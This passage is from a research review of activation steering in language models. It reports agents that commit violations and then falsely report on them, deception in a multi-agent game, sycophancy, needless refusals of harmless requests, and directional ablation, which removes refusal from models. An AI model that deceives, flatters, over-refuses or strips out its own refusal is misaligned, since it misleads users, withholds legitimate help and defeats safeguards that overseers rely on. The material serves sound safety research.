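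Preventing the violation worked better. The team's system checks each proposed action with a classifier. The first time the classifier flags an action, the agent rewrites that turn while the system steers it away from violations. After any later flag, the system asks an approver before anything runs. Across three models and 300 pairs of episodes, violations followed by a false report fell from 9.6% of episodes to 1.1%. Steering a single turn was not enough, because in Gemma 4 it cut immediate violations from 41% to 5.5%, but the agent committed 70% of the averted violations within the next few turns.

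### The Four Bridges game

Honesty steering did much better in a multi-agent game, even though the model wasn't prompted to deceive. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) had four agents choose between four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth 2 points to an agent alone in a room, 1 point each to two agents, and nothing to a larger group. Agents who choose the fourth, a "death room", lose a point. Only one agent learns which room this is, and it is told to maximise its score and that the information is secret.

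The researchers used Qwen3.6-27B as the informed agent and three copies of Gemma 4 31B as the other agents. They steered Qwen with the vector and target-projection method of Herbster and colleagues, and compared this with adversarial honesty training, which fine-tunes the model to stay honest when its input is disturbed. Each row of the table covers 49 games.

| Informed agent | Acted deceptively | Another agent entered the death room | Informed agent had a food room to itself |
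|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 86% | 92% | 80% |
| Steered, strength 0 | 67% | 80% | 76% |
| Steered, strength 12 | 35% | 69% | 71% |
| Steered, strength 24 | 4% | 12% | 35% |
| Steered, strength 36 | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| Honesty training | 6% | 22% | 37% |

Even at strength 0, target projection steers the model by moving its activations to the honest average. Higher strengths move them past that average. At the highest strength, the model was honest in 92% of games and mixed honest with deceptive behaviour in the rest. Its warnings were longer than the trained model's, and the other agents doubted them less often.

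Casey and colleagues use a broad definition of deception that includes staying silent while another agent heads for the death room. Part of the effect may therefore be greater openness rather than fewer false statements. The steered agent also got worse results for itself. The researchers think this happened because it shared the information, but they can't rule out that steering made it less capable. They had limited the length of the agent's private notes to keep the game fast. When they removed the limit in replays, the notes became more repetitive as the steering strength increased.

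Changing the prompt can also greatly reduce deception in this game. In a separate experiment with unsteered commercial models, the researchers told every agent that one of them knew where the death room was. The deception rate fell from 90% to 0% in GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% in Claude Opus 5, but it stayed high in two of the eight models. They didn't try this prompt on Qwen, so we don't know whether it would have matched steering.

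### Sycophancy and the risk of general disagreement

Testing for sycophancy is a related way to test honesty, since a sycophantic model may agree with a claim that it represents as false. But a vector made by subtracting activations for agreement from those for disagreement may simply make the model disagree more often, whether or not the claim is true. Most tests can't detect this because they only present opinions that the model should reject.

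*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) presented both sides of each topic to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For example, the user thinks that cats are better than dogs in one conversation and that dogs are better than cats in another. A model that agrees with both is probably sycophantic, while one that agrees with only one side may have a stable preference. Some topics were settled facts, such as the shape of the Earth. On these topics, steering with a vector that targeted only sycophancy would leave the model's agreement with the true side unchanged.

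Without steering, the model agreed with 93% of the statements on sycophantic topics and 96% of the true statements about settled facts. Steering reduced agreement by 89% on the sycophantic topics and by 14% on the true statements, though the paper elsewhere gives the second reduction as 20% without explaining the difference. The vector therefore suppressed agreement in general, but far more on matters of taste than on facts. Testing only false claims about settled facts would have missed this side effect, because the model rarely agreed with them even without steering.

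On topics such as cats versus dogs, the steered model usually rejected both sides. This can be reasonable for someone who thinks neither is better, but it isn't evidence of greater accuracy. Steering also lowered agreement with both common misconceptions and the corresponding true statements. A more accurate model would have agreed with the true statements more often.

Much of the sycophancy depended on the prompt, which asked the model to answer as a friend in casual conversation. With a neutral prompt and no steering, the model agreed on the sycophantic topics only 5% of the time, less than it did with the casual prompt and steering. Adding the vector to the neutral prompt mostly did harm, because it cut agreement with settled facts from 100% to 70%. These results come from one small model. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the same method barely reduced sycophancy, so Buchan couldn't test whether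 it was selective there.

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, got a more favourable result with vectors not built for sycophancy. They took vectors for roles such as Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate from an existing library and compared them with a CAA vector made from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. Each model chose between two philosophical positions after the user had endorsed one of them, and the researchers measured how strongly it preferred the user's position. On average, the vectors for these three roles reduced this preference 68% as much as the CAA vector did in Gemma 2 27B and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B.

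To check for general disagreement, the team gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims. With the Skeptic, Judge or CAA vector, all 16 replies contained the correct fact, as they did without steering. With Devil's Advocate, three replies were unclear. This seems to conflict with Buchan's result, but the check was too small to settle this. If steering made 14% of replies to true claims wrong, a test with eight such claims would still find no errors about 30% of the time. The studies also used different measures. Buchan recorded whether the model said yes or no, while Kelkar and colleagues had an AI reviewer look for the correct fact anywhere in the reply. A reply that opened with "I must respectfully disagree" and then confirmed the user's true claim would count as wrong under Buchan's measure but correct under Kelkar's.

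Random vectors of the same length also reduced sycophancy in Qwen, which makes its 98% less impressive. The three role vectors beat the average random vector by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations in Qwen, compared with 2.5 to 3.8 in Gemma. A role's name also did not reliably predict its effect. Adding the Scientist or Contrarian vector reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but only subtracting it did so in Qwen.

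## Steering refusal

A refusal is easier to recognise in a reply than a lie, but whether a refusal is right depends on the request. Developers steer refusal to make the model refuse harmful requests more often and to reduce over-refusal, which means declining harmless ones. Over-refusal typically involves requests that only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

### The trade-off between the two aims

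A fixed steering vector applies the same push to every request. Suppose a model computes a refusal score for each request and refuses if the score is above zero. In this invented example, harmful requests score 1.5 on average, and harmless but alarming requests score −1. Scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and steering adds the same amount to every score.

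| Amount added | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 69% | 2% |
| 0 | 93% | 16% |
| 1 | 99% | 50% |

Steering towards refusal prevents a few harmful answers but triples over-refusal. Steering away from it nearly eliminates over-refusal but raises the share of harmful requests the model answers from 7% to 31%. No fixed amount of steering reduces both harmful answers and over-refusal, because the distance between harmful and harmless requests stays the same.

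Experiments show the same trade-off. *PatchBench* (2026) added a refusal vector to every prompt and got high refusal rates on harmful prompts. It chose the strength partly to limit the loss of quality, but performance on harmless prompts still became noticeably worse. *AOR-Bench* (2026) used steering to make audio language models refuse fewer spoken requests that sound harmful but aren't. This reduced over-refusal somewhat, but it could also make the models refuse fewer harmful requests.

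### The refusal direction in 13 chat models

The best-known result on refusal comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, they studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean activation on harmful ones and called the difference the refusal direction.

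They added the vector while giving the models 100 harmless instructions, and the models refused even these. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because it "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but they refused far fewer when the direction was removed using directional ablation.

Removing the refusal direction is a more informative test of how a model works than adding it. Adding it shows only that the direction is sufficient to cause refusal, not that the model normally uses it. Similarly, pressing the test button on a smoke alarm makes it sound, but that doesn't mean the button is involved when there is a fire. If refusal continues after the direction is removed, the model can refuse without it. If refusal stops and the text stays coherent, the direction was necessary, or at least overlapped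 with something that was.

Arditi and colleagues present their result as proof that such a direction exists in each model, not as a careful study of how to find it. They selected each vector for its effect on refusal, so the result doesn't mean that any difference between harmful and harmless texts would work. They note that Panickssery and colleagues' CAA refusal vector worked on multiple-choice questions but not in longer answers. They acknowledge that the name "refusal direction" only describes what the vector does, and that the vector might represent harm or danger instead. The reply about yoga would fit that interpretation.

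### Eleven directions with nearly the same effect

Models decline requests for many reasons besides safety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crimes, requests too incomplete to answer, and "humanizing" requests, which treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were nearly perpendicular. If refusal had only one direction, all 11 should have been nearly parallel. The directions for the safety categories were more similar to one another than to the rest.

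The team then steered three models with each direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. They chose the prompts so that each unsteered model refused exactly half of each group. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

| Source of the direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
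| General safety | 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 94 / 97 |
| Hate speech | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 |
| Unsupported requests | 98 / 97 | 92 / 90 | 97 / 100 |
| Humanizing requests | 100 / 97 | 88 / 85 | 96 / 100 |
| Incomplete requests | 92 / 94 | 65 / 70 | 50 / 47 |

Almost every extra refusal of a harmful prompt came with an extra refusal of a harmless one. Across all 11 directions and three models, the share of correct decisions stayed between 47.5% and 53.5%, compared with 50% without steering. The test exaggerates the problem somewhat, because half of the prompts were ones the models already got wrong. The steering strengths were also high enough to make the models refuse nearly everything, which would make any two directions look alike. But when Joad and colleagues tried weaker steering, refusal and over-refusal still rose together.

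The directions differed more in how they made the model refuse. Steering with the humanizing direction made the model stress that it isn't human, while the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Directions from safety data led to replies about harm or illegality. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found a similar pattern with one direction for refusals due to lack of knowledge and another for refusals on safety grounds. Both generally increased refusal, and each made the model more likely to give the matching reason.

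Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to help explain why such different vectors have similar effects. They found a small set of features active in many kinds of refusal, along with many others specific to one subject or style. Steering with the features most associated with refusal again raised refusal and over-refusal together, while steering with random features had much weaker effects.

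The paper's removal tests are harder to interpret. Removing the safety direction nearly ended refusals in the safety categories but left 30–50% of refusals in categories such as incomplete requests. Yet on a common pool of harmful prompts, removing the same direction changed only 2–14% of refusals. Removing a direction computed from all the categories together had a much broader effect. This suggests that the categories share a component, but it doesn't explain the inconsistency between the two results for the safety direction.

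### How many dimensions refusal has

Two directions at right angles can each cause refusal. Suppose a model refuses whenever a request's coordinates along the two directions add up to more than 1, and harmless requests have the coordinates (0, 0) and harmful ones (2, 2). Adding 2 to either coordinate of a harmless request makes the model refuse it, so each direction is sufficient for refusal. Setting either coordinate of a harmful request to 0 still leaves a sum of 2, so the model refuses anyway and neither direction is necessary. A developer who tested only addition could find one of the directions and mistake it for the only one that causes refusal.

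*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts dimensions using both adding and removing. It defines the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that reliably controls it, beyond which more directions improve neither operation. Wang, Miehling and colleagues tried 1, 2, 3 and 5 directions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent.

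They compared refusals that come from safety training with refusals of harmless questions by a model prompted to refuse everything. For safety refusals, one direction was enough. Adding more barely helped, and removing a single direction suppressed refusal of harmful questions in both models. This agrees with what Arditi and colleagues found. However, different ways of computing the direction gave distinct vectors that worked about equally well, so the result doesn't show that there is only one such direction.

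Removing even five directions wasn't enough to suppress general refusal. In Llama, it had little effect in any of the four test settings. In Qwen, removing several directions changed refusals but also made many replies incoherent. Directions from safety refusals also did little to suppress instructed refusals.

The texts used to compute the directions may explain part of this difference. Wang and colleagues computed the safety directions from harmful and harmless prompts, but the general refusal directions from the last token of complete replies that refused or complied. *Where Steering Signals Come From* found that activations from the end of an answer were a much poorer source of directions than those from the end of a prompt. General refusal may therefore have fewer dimensions than this experiment implies, and the five directions may have missed some of them. The instruction to refuse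 also stayed in the prompt during the test, so it could still influence every token.

### Models in which removal fails

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) repeated the removal test on newer models. On held-out harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3-7B and from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. A single direction therefore explains refusal well in the first two models, but Llama can often refuse without it.

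It fits GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, much worse. Removing the direction taken at the end of the prompt turned only 4% of held-out refusals into coherent answers, and removing one taken at the last token of the model's reasoning turned none. Removing a third direction, averaged over the reasoning, stopped refusal in 88% of cases, but only by making the text incoherent, so counting missing refusals alone would have made it look successful.

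Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in GPT-OSS is spread over more than one direction. Testing three candidates doesn't rule out a better one, but the usual method of finding a refusal direction didn't find one that refusal depends on. The model's written reasoning may partly explain this, since Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that refusal in another reasoning model depends on both its activations and the reasoning it writes.

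The way researchers remove a direction also matters. In a different removal test on OLMo-3, the outcome changed for 50 of 100 harmful requests, with 33 changing from compliance to refusal and 17 from refusal to compliance. Five random directions of the same length changed none. The direction therefore affected the model's decisions, but removing it increased refusals overall.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

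A model could fail to refuse a harmful request because it doesn't detect the harm, or because it detects the harm but still doesn't refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), looked for these two steps at different tokens. They compared requests that models handled correctly with requests that models got wrong, such as harmless ones they refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the chat format's marker tokens after the instruction, they grouped by whether the model would refuse.

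The researchers computed a harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from the end of the prompt. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers couldn't tell the two directions apart from refusals alone. They therefore appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

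This shows that the directions have different effects, but the unchanged "No" is ambiguous. In the comments on the LessWrong post *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by directly eliciting words associated with refusal. If it promotes the word "No", the model would answer "No" whether or not it represented the request as harmful, so the test can't establish that the model's assessment of harm stayed the same.

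The effect of the harmfulness direction has also been only partly reproducible. Reblitz-Richardson found that it reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 23% in a first test but none in a stricter one that matched the vector's length and included a random direction for comparison.

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, looked for the two steps in different parts of the network. To locate recognition, they trained probes to tell harmful from harmless prompts using what each attention or feed-forward part adds to the residual stream. To locate the decision, they converted the residual stream at each layer directly into token probabilities, as if it were the last layer, and calculated

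refusal evidence = log *P*(refusal tokens) − log *P*(compliance tokens)

A part's contribution is the change in refusal evidence when its output is added. Suppose refusal tokens have a total probability of 60% and compliance tokens 20%. The evidence is log(60/20), or about 1.10. If a feed-forward network changes these probabilities to 80% and 10%, the evidence rises to log(80/10), or about 2.08, so the network contributed 0.98. The researchers then subtracted the average contribution on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones.

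One study compared 18 models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Probes could already detect harm before this training, most clearly in early attention, and generally didn't improve after it. However, the feed-forward networks' contribution to refusal increased in all 18 models. The last quarter of the layers made 23% of the positive contributions before training and 64% after it. Changing attention's output affected refusal, but much of that effect disappeared when the later feed-forward outputs were restored to their original values. This suggests that the feed-forward networks turn the harm recognised in attention into refusal.

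Reblitz-Richardson reached a compatible result in OLMo-3. The refusal directions before and after assistant training had a cosine similarity of only 0.155, so the training seems to have built most of the mechanism. The study also swapped activations within 42 pairs of similar harmful and harmless requests, but only along up to 16 directions associated with morality. This partial swap had 66% of a full swap's effect on the model's moral judgments, but only 24% of its effect on refusal. So OLMo's refusal seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm rather than on its broader moral knowledge. The result was different in Llama-3.1-8B, where the partial swap had 79% of the full effect on moral judgments and 85% of the full effect on refusal.

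Harm and refusal can also look more or less separate depending on where researchers measure them. *HARC* (2026) found that the cosine similarity of the two directions varies between layers in Llama-3.1-8B. In layers where the directions are nearly at right angles, a request can activate one without the other. In the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) found directions that distinguished harmful from harmless inputs with a score of at least 0.80, where 0.5 is chance, but these directions didn't control refusal.

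The best way to reduce over-refusal depends on whether the model goes wrong in recognising harm or in deciding to refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that the model tended to represent wrongly refused requests as harmless at the end of the instruction. In that case, a developer could correct the decision to refuse without changing how the model recognises harm. Weng and colleagues found higher harm signals in wrongly refused requests than in harmless requests that the model answered. In that case, part of the mistake lies in recognition, and steering against refusal would not correct that part. Both findings can be true if wrongly refused requests have harm signals between those of harmful and harmless requests, but closer to those of harmless ones.

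### Requests that arrive through tools

A model that reliably refuses a harmful request in a chat may still carry it out when it can use software tools. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on the same harmful requests from the AgentHarm benchmark in several settings. In one, the models had no tools. In another, they could see suitable tools, but the prompt asked for an answer in prose. In a third, the prompt told them to call the tool. The table shows refusal rates for five of the models.

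| Model | No tools | Tools visible, prose requested | Tool call requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

Refusal fell in all eight models. Merely making the tools visible accounted for 23–62% of the total drop, while a system prompt that described the model as an agent but offered no tools had no consistent effect. The comparison is imperfect because an AI judge identified refusals in the chat setting, while the other settings were checked for harmful tool calls.

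The models still represented harm when they had tools, since a direction computed from chat requests separated harmful from harmless tool requests with scores of 0.76 to 0.91. But at similar projections onto a harm direction, the models were less likely to refuse when they had tools. The gap was largest for the requests with the weakest harm signals. Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that models with tools need a stronger harm signal to trigger a refusal. However, the harm directions from the chat and tool settings had cosine similarities of only 0.22 to 0.71, so the same projection may not indicate quite the same level of harm in both.

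### Adding a habit of declining

A direction that makes a model refuse may not be the one it normally uses to refuse. In the invented example with two coordinates, if harmful requests had the coordinates (0, 2) instead of (2, 2), the first coordinate would not contribute to ordinary refusals. Adding 2 to it would still make the model refuse a harmless request. Steering can therefore make a model refuse more often without improving its ability to distinguish the requests it should refuse from those it should answer.

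The refusal vector in *PatchBench* came from the same harmless prompts with refusing and complying endings, so its two groups of texts didn't differ in how harmful the requests were. Such a vector can make an evaluation misleading. The humanizing direction of Joad and colleagues made Gemma refuse every harmful prompt in the test, but it tends to produce refusals about not being human, not about the harm. These still count as successes in the refusal rate. The effect may also fail to carry over to new settings. If a vector mainly promotes the opening words of an apology, it may do little when the model's next output is a tool call. This is an inference, since Rodríguez and colleagues didn't steer their models towards refusal.

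A better approach is to make steering depend on whether harm is detected in the request. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several methods of this kind. CAST applies the refusal vector only if a test of the activations detects a request that should be refused, and SafeSwitch uses a trained probe for the same purpose. AdaSteer adjusts the steering strength using both a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. AlphaSteer learns a shift that depends on the activation and is constrained to leave activations for harmless requests almost unchanged.

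The formula for smoothly varying steering, *h*′ = *h* + (*s* · *h*) *u*, shows how such a constraint can work. Suppose harmless requests have activations such as (3, 0) and harmful ones (3, 2). With *s* = (0, 1), the added term (*s* · *h*) *u* is zero for the harmless request and 2*u* for the harmful one. Unlike a fixed shift, this steering can raise refusal of harmful requests without increasing over-refusal. Real activations are less cleanly separated, so some harmless requests would still be steered. *ALTSTEER* itself also steers the reply towards a constructive alternative, so that a refusal doesn't have to end the conversation.

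Errors in the harm signal still cause errors in steering, and the signal may be less reliable when tools are involved. Rodríguez and colleagues computed a harm direction from chat requests in Llama-3.1-8B. A random harmful request had a higher projection onto this direction than a random harmless one 94.7% of the time for chat requests, but only 80.9% of the time for tool requests.

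## Costs to fluency, knowledge and reasoning

A vector meant to make a model more honest or less toxic also acts while the model does arithmetic, recalls a date or follows a formatting instruction. The rise in perplexity under ActAdd was an early sign that this can do damage. Researchers have since measured the damage on exams, maths problems and conversations, and compared it with any damage from prompting for the same behaviour.

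### How a constant vector interferes with other work

A fixed vector changes every token it is added to, including tokens that have nothing to do with the concept. Small errors can then build up over a long calculation. If steering left each step of a solution correct 97% of the time, a 20-step solution would be error-free only 54% of the time.

Because of superposition, the vector also moves the activation along directions that other computations use. Adding *αv* changes the projection onto another unit direction *u* by *α*(*v* · *u*). Suppose *v* represents cheerfulness, *u* represents subtraction, their dot product is 0.1 and *α* is 5. Every token's activation then moves 0.5 units along the subtraction direction, even if the text contains no maths. Most overlaps are smaller. In 1,600 dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors is typically about 0.025 in size. But the later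 layers use many directions, and a constant vector shifts the activation along each one by the same amount at every token, so the shifts don't average out across tokens.

Even a vector at right angles to everything the model uses would do some harm, because the model rescales its activations. At a relative dose of 1, such a vector makes the activation 41% longer, and rescaling shrinks the original content to 71% of its size. At a relative dose of 3, the original content shrinks to 32%.

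Steering can also disturb attention. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied this in query steering, which adds the vector inside the attention heads instead of to the residual stream. Each head computes a query *q* for the current token and a key *k*ⱼ for every token *j* so far. The score of token *j* is *q* · *k*ⱼ divided by √*d*, where *d* is the number of entries in a key, and the head converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. Adding *λr* to the query changes each score to

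*s*ⱼ′ = *s*ⱼ + *λ*(*r* · *k*ⱼ)/√*d*

If the added term were the same for every token, the attention weights wouldn't change. They change only because *r* matches some keys better than others.

In an invented example, the token with the price of a pizza has an attention score of 3, and 20 filler words each have a score of 0. The price token gets 50% of the attention because its weight, e³, is about 20, which matches the filler words' combined weight. If steering raises each filler word's score to 1 and leaves the price token's score at 3, the price token's share falls to 27%.

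Luo and colleagues found that in contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of a head's attention. Query steering often moved attention from these tokens to the rest, and did so more at higher strengths. In one maths problem, a model steered towards power-seeking wrote that the cost of the pizza was missing, although the question stated it.

### Prompting and fine-tuning as competitors

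Damage of this kind would be acceptable if there were no cheaper way to get the same behaviour. An early large comparison came from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, who steered two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models towards hundreds of concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept (*C*), for relevance to the user's instruction (*I*) and for fluency (*F*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

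overall = 3 / (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*)

The combined score is zero if any of the three scores is zero. A fluent reply about the bridge that ignores the question therefore scores 0, whereas its ordinary average would be 1.33.

Prompting performed best, followed by fine-tuning. The only competitive steering method learned its vector by gradient descent. Steering with a difference of means did worse, and steering with sparse autoencoder features did worse still.

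In *Steering LLMs?*, a reply to this result, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) attribute the poor performance of sparse autoencoders partly to bad labels. They matched features to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts instead of relying on automated descriptions, kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as the fine-tuning baseline from the original benchmark.

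Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge that sparse autoencoders still didn't match prompting, despite the claim in the paper's subtitle that they can outperform simple baselines. The comparison with fine-tuning is also uneven because the fine-tuning score came from the old concepts. Prompting did better on the new, simpler concepts than on the old ones, so fine-tuning might have too. A developer who needs a particular concept can't choose from the 50 best matches. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for production. They add that prompting has a built-in advantage because these models were trained to follow instructions.

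### SteerScope

The AxBench score counts only two kinds of damage, to relevance and to fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents SteerScope, an evaluation suite that covers many more. The paper compares 23 methods on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Eight methods compute a vector without optimisation, nine train an intervention for each concept, and two use a separate network to generate the intervention from a description of the concept. The other four are baselines: a prompt written by another model, a fixed prompt, full fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

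SteerScope has 15 metrics. One measures how clearly the reply expresses the target concept. Eleven measure side effects:

- relevance and fluency
- knowledge, language understanding, mathematics and the following of precise instructions
- truthfulness
- two forms of social bias
- harmful requests answered and harmless requests refused

The last three metrics measure how much of the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the amount and choice of training data.

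To combine the side effects, Yang and colleagues subtract the steered score from the unsteered one on each metric, divide by the metric's range and average the eleven results:

composite side effect = (1/11) Σ (unsteered − steered) / range

They reversed the sign for metrics where a lower score is better. A composite of 0.10 means that the model lost, on average, 10% of each metric's range. They calculated the composite at up to 14 strengths per method, which gives a curve of effect against damage for each adjustable method. A comparison at a single strength could make a method look good or bad just because of the strength chosen.

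On both models, every activation steering method that had a stronger effect than the model-written prompt also had a larger composite side effect. A-PSR, which learns a direction for every layer and a rule for how strongly to apply it at each token, came closest to being an exception. It beat the prompt on AxBench's overall score. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points out of 2 on the smaller model and by 1.30 on the larger one, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Because A-PSR had a stronger effect as well as a larger side effect, it isn't strictly worse than prompting.

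Equal weights are an arbitrary choice, so Yang and colleagues also drew a million random sets of weights. When every set was equally likely, in more than 99.8% of draws no competing setting beat the prompt on both effect and side effects. When the draws put nearly all the weight on a few metrics, the share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. A developer who cares about only one or two kinds of damage may therefore find a method that beats the prompt.

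The table shows relevance and fluency results for the 9-billion-parameter model, with 50 concepts and English prompts. Each adjustable method ran at the strength that gave its best AxBench score. All three columns use a two-point scale.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a model | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
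| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| AxBench's learned vector | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

For each point gained on concept, the difference of means lost 0.83 points on relevance, compared with 0.14 for A-PSR and 0.04 for the model-written prompt. The fixed prompt did much worse on relevance than the model-written one, probably because it instructed the model to bring up the concept even if the answer made no sense.

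Methods without optimisation generally had worse trade-offs than learned ones across the whole suite. Yang and colleagues suggest that training gives a learned method feedback on the text it produces, whereas averaging activations does nothing to limit the effect on the rest of the model's behaviour. However, the learned vector from AxBench lost more relevance than anything else in the table.

On the smaller model, weak steering with some vectors raised accuracy on MMLU, an exam unrelated to the steered concepts. Reversing those vectors removed the gain or turned it into a loss. If steering did harm only by disturbing the activations, adding a vector and subtracting it should have lowered accuracy about equally. The asymmetry suggests that the vectors overlap with directions the model uses to answer the exam questions.

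The damage also grew when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. On the smaller model, 13 methods had a large enough effect to compare. Relevance fell more than in English for 11 of them and fluency fell more for 9, although most expressed the concept about as strongly as in English. For the difference of means, the loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58.

A-PSR needs many labelled examples to outperform prompting. With the full 144 per concept, its overall gain on the larger model was 1.18, compared with 1.03 for the prompt. In a separate test with 24 examples, A-PSR gained 0.91 and the prompt 1.06. The difference of means kept a larger share of its effect with few examples, but its effect with the full set was smaller than A-PSR's.

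SteerScope's results may not carry over to every use of steering. Its models date from 2024 and are small by current standards. All the single-layer methods steered layer 20, which is about three quarters of the way through the smaller model but only halfway through the larger one, and some methods might do better at other layers. Most importantly, the targets are largely topics, and prompting is well suited to making a model mention a topic. The comparison is weaker evidence about honesty, where the prompt itself may cause the model to deceive.

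### Exam questions with a commercial tool

A developer using an off-the-shelf tool may not search for a good steering strength. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, at its default strength. Auto Steer takes a request such as "be funny", generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds sparse autoencoder features that distinguish the two sets, and sets those features to new values.

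The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B to reason through 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, under 14 such requests. Another model rated behaviour and coherence from 1 to 5.

| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, unsteered | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
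| 70B, unsteered | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best overall balance. Prompting preserved accuracy, but it barely changed the behaviour on the 70B model, so it's hard to say that it gets the same result with less loss of accuracy.

Accuracy varied widely around the average, depending on the request. The 8B model answered 60.8% of questions correctly when steered to be concise, 32.2% when steered to be humorous, and 24.7% when steered to be educational, which is about what guessing would achieve on questions with four options. Requests that suit an exam answer, such as being diplomatic, lowered accuracy only a little, while emotional and creative ones lowered it the most.

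Some of the drop in accuracy may reflect formatting failures rather than lost knowledge. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if it wasn't in the required format, which happened mostly in incoherent replies. Coherence and accuracy were moderately correlated, at about 0.3 in both models. A lower steering strength might have avoided much of the damage, but the researchers didn't test one.

### Collapse in long conversations

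Tests on single replies can also understate how much steering degrades a model's output. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) steered three models through ten-turn conversations about decisions such as leaving a stable job. They used CAA vectors for two pairs of competing values, including self-direction versus security, and reported results at the lowest strength that had a clear effect. The table gives average coherence out of 100 when the simulated user favoured the value the model was steered towards. The adaptive version of CAA steers less when the activation already points towards the target.

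| Model | Unsteered | Prompt, towards security | CAA, towards security | Adaptive CAA, towards security | CAA, towards self-direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.5 | 78.5 | 25.0 | 46.3 | 87.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.9 | 92.8 | 28.5 | 74.1 | 91.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.1 | 92.9 | 79.3 | 84.2 | 92.5 |

Steering towards security made the two smaller models repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, but steering with the same vector in the opposite direction did no harm. Testing only one direction can therefore miss a complete breakdown in the other.

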